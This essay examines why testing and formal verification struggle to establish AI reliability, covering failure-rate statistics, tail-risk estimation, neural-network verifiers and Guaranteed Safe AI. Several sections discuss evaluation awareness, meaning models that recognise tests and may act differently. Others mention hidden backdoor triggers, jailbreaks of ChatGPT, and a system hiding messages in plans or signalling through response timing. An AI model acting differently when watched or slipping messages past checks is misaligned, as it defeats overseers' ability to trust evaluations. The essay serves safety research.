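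### A billion hours

A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. If engineers tested ten copies at once, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average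 to appear. With ten thousand copies, it would take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from a program's record of improvement. They took data from a program whose failure rate had dropped as programmers removed six bugs, and assumed the trend would continue. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

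Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an observer's beliefs and updates them on the test results. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing will survive a further time t with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. It would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

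An observer who starts out confident needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests a system for only a thousand hours can't conclude that it will probably last a million hours unless they more or less believed it already. A good record for the method used to build the system doesn't help much either. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and we start with no opinion about it, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of failing. A proof might justify a stronger starting belief, though Littlewood and Strigini thought it hard to say how much stronger.

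Language models are in some ways easier to test than aircraft, because developers can count failures per question instead of per hour and run thousands of copies at once. To bound the failure rate at one in a million, they need three million questions, which is feasible. But people ask language models billions of questions every day, and at one failure in a million, a billion questions would produce about a thousand failures.

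These calculations all assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use, that someone judges each outcome correctly, and that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use.

### Whether the test resembles use

The first assumption raises the problem of induction, which goes back to Hume. He asked what justifies us in expecting the sun to rise tomorrow, given that we can't prove that it will by reasoning alone. The regularity of nature so far is a reason to expect regularity tomorrow only if we assume that the future will be like the past, which is what we were trying to justify.

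Random sampling avoids part of the problem. If the librarians had a list of every question that readers will ever ask, they could test 3,000 drawn at random without assuming that the rest are similar, because a common kind of failure would very likely turn up in the sample. But they can only draw from questions that people have already asked or that someone has made up, so they still have to assume that future questions will be similar. Littlewood and Strigini describe their field's techniques for predicting reliability as "essentially sophisticated forms of extrapolation".

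A well-tested theory can make extrapolation more reasonable. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen gives the example of gravity, which works the same way on the Moon as on Earth. He thinks researchers have few theories of deep learning that extrapolate this far. Engineers can also often rely on continuity. A bridge that holds a hundred tonnes, for example, will normally hold fifty. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software, like Paulson's exploding car, offers no such assurance.

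Language models can be very sensitive to small changes in a question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model reworded about 300 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The researchers estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with a probability of about 5 in a trillion. For a version that asked for ways to "belittle" someone instead, the estimate was 1.5 in a thousand, or 300 million times higher. Estimates as small as the first are probably rough, but the estimates for many other requests also changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording.

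Tests can also miss harmful answers because of how the model picks its words. Testers often record one answer per question, with the model always picking the most probable next token, whereas in ordinary use it usually picks tokens partly at random. When Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B the first way, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

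### Independent trials and correct judgements

Suppose the librarians' 3,000 questions consist of 30 questions with a hundred versions of each. If the assistant's failures depend mainly on the subject and hardly at all on the wording, the librarians have learned about only 30 subjects, and the rule of three gives a bound of one in ten. Similarly, asking a language model the same question 3,000 times may produce independent answers, but the bound applies only to that question.

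Independence also matters when developers use a second model to catch the first one's failures. If the first fails on one question in a thousand and the second misses one failure in a thousand, multiplying the rates to get one undetected failure per million questions is valid only if the two models fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this condition doesn't hold for programs that separate teams have written for the same job. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Language models that learned from much the same text probably share weaknesses in this way.

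Someone also has to decide whether each answer counts as a failure. Butler and Finelli noted that this can take much longer than running the program. For language models, testers often give the job to another model, as Angell and colleagues did, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge catches a share s of the failures, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n).

A judge that catches 80% of failures would weaken the bound for 3,000 questions only slightly, from one in 1,000 to one in 800. But if the judge never detects a particular kind of failure, no number of tests can bound how often that kind occurs. A model that misleads people skilfully might also mislead the judge.

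### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers therefore have to consider whether a model will behave differently because they are testing it, a problem that Littlewood and Strigini didn't have with flight computers.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark. A transcript's score was the share of these answers that classified it as an evaluation. A model's AUROC is the probability that it gives a random evaluation transcript a higher score than a random transcript from real use, with ties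 counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model had the highest AUROC.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often models think about it unprompted, or whether they then act differently. The public transcripts may also differ from a company's real traffic. The scores varied with which model had written the replies in a transcript, so the models were partly reacting to style.

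Other researchers look for unprompted signs of test awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% over its training. They also cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and found such reasoning in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs on one kind of test. These figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

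Models can become more aware of being tested even when developers aren't training for it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies models' reasoning about how a task is graded or who is overseeing it. OpenAI reports that this reasoning became more common in o3 and newer models during some training meant only to improve their abilities. It increased in games and tests of ability as well as in tests of alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. A critical post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, disputes how the researchers read their transcripts.

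If a model can recognise tests, the rule of three gives a weaker bound. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 3,000 tests, only the 300 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves otherwise. The bound on its failure rate rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and it holds only if those 300 tests are typical of real use. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound. Testers don't know what percentage of tests a model recognises, so they can't simply correct for it.

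A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues mention that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it recognises that nothing there has real consequences. Errors in either direction can make the result hard to use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

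### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

One of several ways researchers have developed to learn more from testing is to measure how close each test came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a question's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. A question might get a safe answer in a test even if its elicitation probability is one in a thousand. The researchers measure this probability for a modest number of questions and use the highest probabilities to predict what would happen with many more questions.

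Let Q(n) be the value such that only one question in n has an elicitation probability of Q(n) or higher. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, a graph of −ln(−ln Q(n)) against ln n is a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this. They fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

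For example, suppose that −ln Q(n) is 8 for n = 100 and 4 for n = 1,000. It halves when n grows tenfold, so on a straight line it will halve again each time:

| Questions (n) | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.37 |

A developer who tested a thousand questions would find none that the model fails more than about 2% of the time. She could learn from the forecast that the model will probably fail the worst of 100,000 questions more than a third of the time.

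Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, among other things. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the data underestimated the risk much more often. However, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of questions depends on the line staying straight far beyond that range.

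Measuring small elicitation probabilities directly takes a lot of sampling. Angell and colleagues reduce the work with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration by giving each answer x the weight

(probability of x in the original model) / (probability of x in the altered copy).

Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer with a probability of one in ten and the original with a probability of one in 10,000, so the answer gets a weight of 0.001. If it appears 50 times in 500 samples from the copy, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The original model would probably not have given this answer in 500 samples. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They used it for false statements and flattery as well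 as harmful requests. The method requires access to the model's weights and a copy that fails in the same ways as the original, and its accuracy depends on the judge's.

Both methods help with failures too rare to show up in an ordinary test. Jones and colleagues assume that test questions come from the same distribution as questions in use, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their questions to the model. Neither method corrects for evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves differently in tests will also have different elicitation probabilities in tests.

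### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling typical questions. In adversarial search, a person or a program tries many inputs, keeps those that bring the system closest to failing, and varies them. This can find failures that random questions would almost never reveal, and a single failure refutes a claim that the system never fails.

A search that finds a failure doesn't give a failure rate, because the testers chose the questions for being difficult. Jones and colleagues point out that the failure may be too rare ever to come up in use. A search that finds none is even harder to interpret. The search program may have got stuck on inputs that looked promising, or it may have varied the wording of questions when it should have varied the documents attached to them. To treat such a search as evidence of safety, testers have to assume that it would have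 found a failure if there were one.

For any finite set of tests, some possible program passes all of them and fails on another input, so tests of inputs and outputs alone can't rule out every failure unless they cover every input. Testers therefore need another reason to think their system isn't such a program.

### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's activations, the numbers its units compute while it processes a text, might provide such a reason. A probe is a simple formula meant to extract a particular piece of information from these numbers. If a probe could reliably detect when a model recognises a test, testers would know which results to doubt, even if the model wrote nothing about being tested.

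Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open models using 16 pairs of short texts from an earlier study. In each pair, one text told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. They used these scores to try to separate real chat messages from prompts in an honesty benchmark. For every model, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The benchmark prompts also differ from ordinary chats in subject and style, so the probes may have been detecting some of those differences instead.

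The probes' readings barely matched what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the prompts with the most test-like activations weren't noticeably more likely to produce such a sign. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. We can't determine from the correlation whether the models registered that they were in a test without mentioning it or the probe measured something other than awareness.

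Testers can learn more by changing the activations. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "evaluator" side in Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models, all three mentioned being in a test more often. This suggests that the direction is related to awareness of being tested. Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which changing similar directions also changed safety-relevant behaviour. In principle, testers could suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see whether it still behaves well.

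They would then be testing an altered model and would have to assume that it behaves as the original does in real use. Strong changes can damage a model, and in Heidari and colleagues' experiments some settings made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. A gentler change might leave some of the awareness. To check whether the change had worked, testers would probably use another probe, and they would have to show that this one measures awareness too.

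## Proofs about trained networks and the world around them

After training, a network's weights stop changing, so the network is a fixed function that maps numbers to numbers. People can prove properties of this function without knowing why training produced it. A proof can also cover every input in a range, even if there are infinitely many and no one could test them all.

### Bounding every output at once

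A common kind of unit in neural networks, the ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. A very small network might have one input x, two such units and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x)
y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the specification is that y is never negative when x is between −1 and 1. A tester could try x = 0.5 and get y = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, but this checks only one input.

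A verifier can instead push the whole interval through the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₁. The second unit cuts off the negative half of its input, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 0 − 1 = −1. The upper bound is 2 − 0 = 2. So y lies between −1 and 2, which is true but doesn't prove the specification.

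In fact, y is never negative. The calculation allowed negative values because it treated h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x. Its worst case requires h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, which can't happen because h₁ is 0 only when x is −1 and h₂ is 1 only when x is 1.

The verifier can split the interval at 0 and try again. When x is between −1 and 0, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is between 0 and 1, so y is also between 0 and 1. When x is between 0 and 1, h₁ is between 1 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. The output can't be negative in either half, which proves the specification. Splitting a problem until the bounds are good enough is called "branch and bound".

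A verifier can also track formulas instead of pairs of numbers. In the second half of the interval, h₁ is x + 1 and h₂ is x, so their difference is exactly 1. If x could have either sign, the graph of ReLU(x) would bend, and the verifier would have to enclose it between two straight lines, which would loosen the bounds a little. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools in this annual contest now mostly combine straight-line bounds with branch and bound.

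### Why large networks are hard to verify

The bounds for each layer depend on the bounds for the layer before, so any looseness builds up. If each layer by itself made the interval twice as wide as necessary, ten layers would make it about a thousand times too wide.

More splitting makes the bounds tighter, but each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 units each, so there can be up to 2^300 combinations. Verifiers can usually skip nearly all of them, because the bounds show that many units have only one possible case or that a whole group of cases is safe. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

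Verifiers probably can't be this fast on every network. One of the competition's benchmarks turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each letter that satisfies every condition. The network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

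The benchmark has 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. PyRAT, which came third overall in 2025, solved all of the first 50 but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable. A tool can refute a specification by finding one bad input, but to prove the specification it has to rule out every bad input.

### The size of the networks in the competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest, which had 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 benchmarks. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar numbers). Qwen3-32B, one of the language models that Heidari and colleagues probed for signs of test awareness, has about 230 times as many.

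The figure of 138 million slightly overstates what has been achieved, because some of the problems for that network let only one pixel of an image vary. The benchmark whose networks were closest in design to a language model used two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, which its designers deliberately kept shallow and narrow. Medium-sized networks are also still difficult. The winner in 2025 settled 64.5% of 200 problems about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, though the designers had removed the easiest problems.

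Most of the specifications are about robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change the answer. One benchmark, safeNLP, comes closer to honesty. It includes a small network that helps recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model first turns each question into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reworded each question in several ways and found the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier had to show that the network gives every point in the box the right label. In 2025, the winning tool settled all 1,080 problems in safeNLP, which also covers medical questions. It proved 433 of the specifications and found counterexamples to the other 647.

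The 433 proofs are about boxes of numbers rather than sentences, so a wording that nobody thought of may fall outside the boxes. The network also only recognises the question, so a chatbot could pass this check and still claim to be human.

### Certificates from random noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, uses a different technique that works for much larger networks because it doesn't require examining the weights. Other researchers had already proposed the technique, but Cohen and colleagues proved the best possible guarantee for it.

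To classify a picture, the method makes many copies of it and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The network labels all the copies, and the "smoothed" classifier answers with the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier will then give the same answer for every picture within a distance of

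R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326, because such a variable is below 2.326 in 99% of cases. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The formula comes from a worst case. Of all the networks that label 99% of the noisy copies "cat", the easiest to fool is one that separates cats from everything else with a flat boundary. If an attacker moves the picture a distance d straight towards the boundary, the share of "cat" labels falls to

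Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

With only two labels, the answer changes when this share reaches one half. This happens at d = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 1.16 for the numbers above. For any other network with the same p_A, changing the answer would take a shift at least this large.

Each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these values. A typical colour picture for these networks has 150,528 values. A distance of 1.16 would let an attacker change every value by about 0.003, which is less than one step of brightness on an ordinary screen, or change a single value across its full range.

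Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Suppose the network labels all 300 noisy copies of an image as a cat. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that p_A is at least 0.99, which gives the radius of 1.16. If the network labeled all of 300,000 copies as a cat, the radius would rise only to about 2.13.

The certificate therefore combines a theorem with a statistical test. The test avoids some of the usual problems because the tester generates the noise. She knows that the samples are independent and come from the right distribution, and she doesn't have to assume that future noise will be like past noise. The remaining risk is that an estimate will be wrong by chance. If she certifies a thousand pictures at 95% confidence, she should expect up to 50 wrong estimates. Cohen and colleagues used 99.9% confidence and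 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier was correct and certified to a distance of 0.5 for 49% of pictures.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most proofs about networks treat the weights as exact real numbers, but computers round. A computer that keeps only four digits would round 1,000 plus 0.4 back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 would give 1,001 after rounding. Real computers keep more digits, but a network may do billions of additions, and different chips do them in different orders.

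In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit verifiers that don't properly account for rounding. They searched for pictures that a verifier could only just certify as robust. Near some of these, they found pictures that the network misclassified, even though the verifier had ruled this out. They also constructed networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results.

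The competition has had similar trouble. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. They counted two incorrect results for a tool called CORA when counterexamples had to work exactly on their own machine, and 20 when they allowed an error of one in a million, because more counterexamples were then valid. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples and decided that a counterexample that works only within a small tolerance can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the answer in borderline cases can still depend on the software.

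A verifier can round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up so that they also cover the computer's rounding errors. PyRAT, for example, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. So Zac Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in arguing, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that treating a computer's numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions "completely irrelevant". But accounting for rounding makes the bounds looser, and it is only safe if it covers every order in which the chip might do the additions.

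Verifiers can contain ordinary bugs too. One benchmark in 2025 consisted of 50 specifications that its designers had deliberately made false, with counterexamples that are hard to find. One tool reported proving 12 of them, and another, CORA, reported proving 18. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as the seL4 team's tools do.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

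The verifiers in the competition don't require an understanding of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether such an understanding can make proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest number in a list.

A tool can prove how accurately a model finds the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 by running it on all 16.8 million possible lists. This is impractical for lists of ten numbers, because there are more than a billion billion of them. But researchers can work out from the weights that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies that number to the output. A proof can then check that larger numbers get more attention than smaller ones, which involves only 4,096 pairs, and that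 the copying works for each of the 64 numbers. Together, these facts imply that the model is right on a large share of all lists.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and they generally guaranteed a lower accuracy. Explanations that fitted the model more closely led to higher guaranteed accuracy. The main obstacle was small leftover numbers in the weights that no explanation accounted for. A proof has to assume that these all push the answer in the wrong direction at once, much as interval propagation assumes that h₁ is at its smallest when h₂ is at its largest. In a network with many layers, these worst-case errors would add up.

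The work is a promising way to use interpretability, since a wrong explanation leads to a weak proof instead of a false one. But the task has an exact specification, because everybody agrees which number in a list is the largest.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Proofs about a network's outputs don't show what those outputs will do in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose adding a mathematical description of the world to the proof. They think that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had spent months evaluating it. Someone could also hide a harmful behaviour in a model so well that finding it without knowing the trigger would be as hard as breaking a code.

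The proposal has three parts. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, a *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a water tank, and the specification is that the water never gets hotter than 80 degrees. According to the world model, the heater warms the water by between 1 and 3 degrees per minute. The verifier checks plans with interval propagation, the same method described earlier for networks. If the water is at 50 degrees and the system plans to heat it for ten minutes, the verifier calculates a final temperature between 60 and 80 degrees and accepts the plan. It would reject a plan to heat the water for eleven minutes, because the water could reach 83 degrees.

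Dalrymple and colleagues also accept guarantees weaker than a proof that nothing will ever go wrong: a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that will approach a correct limit if the computer runs long enough. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Dalrymple paper, places proven limits at levels 8 to 9 of that paper's scale for verifiers and such estimates at levels 6 to 7. The estimates are much less useful because nobody may know how far the current figure is from the correct limit. For example, the calculation might not yet have found a rare way for the tank to overheat.

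Ammann uses these grades to answer Andrew Dickson, whose essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accuses the approach's supporters of promising zero failure rates. She says the proposal never promised complete safety. Her answer seems fair, although the word "guaranteed" is easy to misread that way.

### Whether the world model is accurate

The main objection is that the proposal only moves the difficulty to the world model. Hatfield-Dodds says someone still has to convince him that the model matches the real world closely enough, and he would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and why. Dickson similarly argues that the guarantees apply only to simplified representations of the world, which is essentially Fetzer's argument about programs.

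Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but she points out that the model can be inexact as long as it is *sound*, meaning that its statements are true. The model of the tank gives limits on the temperature after ten minutes rather than an exact prediction, and the proof works if the real temperature stays within them. This also answers Dickson's complaint that a proof would need complete data about the starting conditions. If the thermometer could be wrong by two degrees, the verifier can start from a range of 48 to 52 and allow nine minutes of heating instead of ten.

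I think this reply is right about exactness but doesn't answer the main objection, because soundness is also a claim about the real tank. A faulty heater might warm the water by 5 degrees per minute. The engineers could raise the limit in the model to 5, but the verifier would then allow only six minutes of heating from 50 degrees. If they tried to account for every conceivable fault, the verifier would never let the system turn the heater on. They have to choose a limit, and they will base it on measurements of real heaters, with the usual problems of extrapolating from tests.

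Engineers routinely choose such limits for well-understood machines, but nobody knows how to choose them for people. One commenter asked Ammann what a sound model of human psychology would look like. Another suggested that she might assume no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate a person, but admitted that no one knows the number.

Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to a safer backup system when they differ. If the water warmed by 4 degrees in a minute, the monitor would turn the heater off. A critic who had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted liked this idea but said a real guarantee would make it pointless. But the guarantee holds only if the model is correct, so a monitor that checks the model is still useful. It helps only if it detects the error before any harm occurs.

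Her example of a successful model is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to play well. But she acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, so the model was useful without meeting the higher standard of soundness.

### Other objections and replies

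Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the proposal doesn't require verifying the weights, because the verifier checks the system's plans. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, describes this as a gatekeeper. The AI system must supply a proof with each plan, and a simple program checks the proof before the plan is carried out. Like a filter on a network's output, this can provide a guarantee that holds whatever the network has learned.

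Dickson expects any guarantees to last only a short time. Ammann thinks short guarantees can be enough if there is a simple backup. Every few seconds, the verifier would only need to show that the backup could still keep the water below 80 degrees if it took over after the next step or two, rather than that the AI system will control the tank safely for a year. This works for a tank because turning off the heater is safe, but a backup that takes over after a user has read a false statement is too late to help.

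A clever system might also hide a message or a harmful side effect in a plan that passes every check. Ammann would require a proof that the plan is the only correct one. The system could then only supply the plan or refuse, so its choice would convey at most one bit. A commenter pointed out that it could still send signals through the time it takes to answer, a side channel that also affects CaMeL. The requirement would also exclude most tasks, since few problems outside mathematics have exactly one acceptable solution.

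The two sides have argued at length about machines that make DNA. An earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro proposed formal safety guarantees for these machines, and Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in biology. Omohundro replied that a safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Such a proof is much more realistic, but the evidence that the approved sequences are safe would come from the board and its experiments. Ammann suggested a broader check of whether a virus's proteins could get it into human cells, but this would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

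Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and hardware that is hard to tamper with. These would make it harder for someone to swap in a different system, though Fetzer's point about faulty hardware would still apply.

Both sides expect AI to make proofs easier to produce, and there is some evidence for this. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition took its developers two months to write with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. But Dickson thinks writing the world model and the specification is harder than finding the proof. Ammann hopes AI assistants will help with those too, while people check the results. She doesn't want to automate the modelling completely, because a misaligned assistant could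 then put its own errors into the model.

Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when he co-wrote the paper, funds some of this research through a programme called Safeguarded AI. In early 2025, it was funding a language for writing world models that can express uncertainty both as ordinary probabilities and as ranges with no probabilities attached, such as "between 1 and 3 degrees". The critic from the workshop called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the paper was less than a year old and that the projects funded by ARIA should serve as tests.

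### Why chatbots are a poor fit

The same critic complained that supporters cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is needed. Ammann had already partly addressed this in her reply to earlier critics. She hopes that many narrow applications, for example in power grids and water supplies, will together make society much harder to attack. That could be very valuable even if the approach never makes a general-purpose assistant safe.

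The two sides disagree less about honesty than their tone suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that developers may want to require an AI system to be "truthful". Dickson says nobody should expect chatbots that come with a proof that they will never misinform. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots either, because natural language is so open-ended that a formal specification of safety seems out of reach.

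## What honesty means and how it is tested

Nobody has written a formal specification of an honest chatbot, so developers test for honesty instead. They have to define failure before they can count failures, and even an ordinary answer can be a failure under one definition but not another.

### Definitions that disagree

Suppose a language model at a library's front desk tells a reader, "The library closes at eight." The model believes this, but the library closes at six today because of a holiday, so the answer is false. Now suppose the model believes that the library closes at six, but says eight because it was instructed to keep readers in the building. If the librarians have just extended the hours to eight, the answer is true even though the model believes it is false.

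Most definitions of AI honesty compare a model's statements with its beliefs, and some add a condition about intent. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines dishonesty as making statements that contradict the model's own beliefs, with the explicit or implicit intent that a human accept them as true. A model playing a villain in a story isn't dishonest under this definition, because it doesn't intend anyone to believe what the villain says.

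A speaker can also mislead people with a statement she believes. A model asked when the library closes might answer, "The café is open until eight," intending the user to conclude that the library is too. The model has said nothing it believes to be false, so it meets Shanghai AI Lab's definition of honesty, but it would not meet a definition that rules out any intent to mislead.

Calibration also differs from honesty. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. But if she has seen the radar and knows that it will rain today, she isn't saying what she believes. Another forecaster may sincerely report 90% confidence and be right only 60% of the time, which makes him honest but badly calibrated.

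Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a broader definition based on a model's own probabilities. Under this definition, a system shouldn't seek approval by saying things its probabilities indicate are false or misleading, by leaving things out, or by distorting its confidence. They treat factual accuracy as a separate goal and would measure it with calibration and forecasting scores. To test honesty, they suggest rewording questions to see whether a model's stated confidence follows its internal probabilities or the user's approval. This is difficult because the probabilities a tester can most easily read are for the next token. If a model is asked when a library closes, the probability of the word "eight" depends on how the answer is phrased as well as on when the model thinks the library closes.

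### What a model believes

To apply a belief-based definition, testers need a way to find out what a model believes. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs and, if they do, whether anyone could identify those beliefs.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that models have something close enough to beliefs to study. It cites a network trained on moves in the board game Othello that kept an internal record of the board, and Llama 2 models whose activations represent places and dates in an orderly way. Other researchers found that once a model has encoded a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it uses the fact across many prompts. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when asked how to get to the French capital.

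Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that this answer agrees with its answers to related questions. They leave open whether this is belief in the human sense. In their tests, larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

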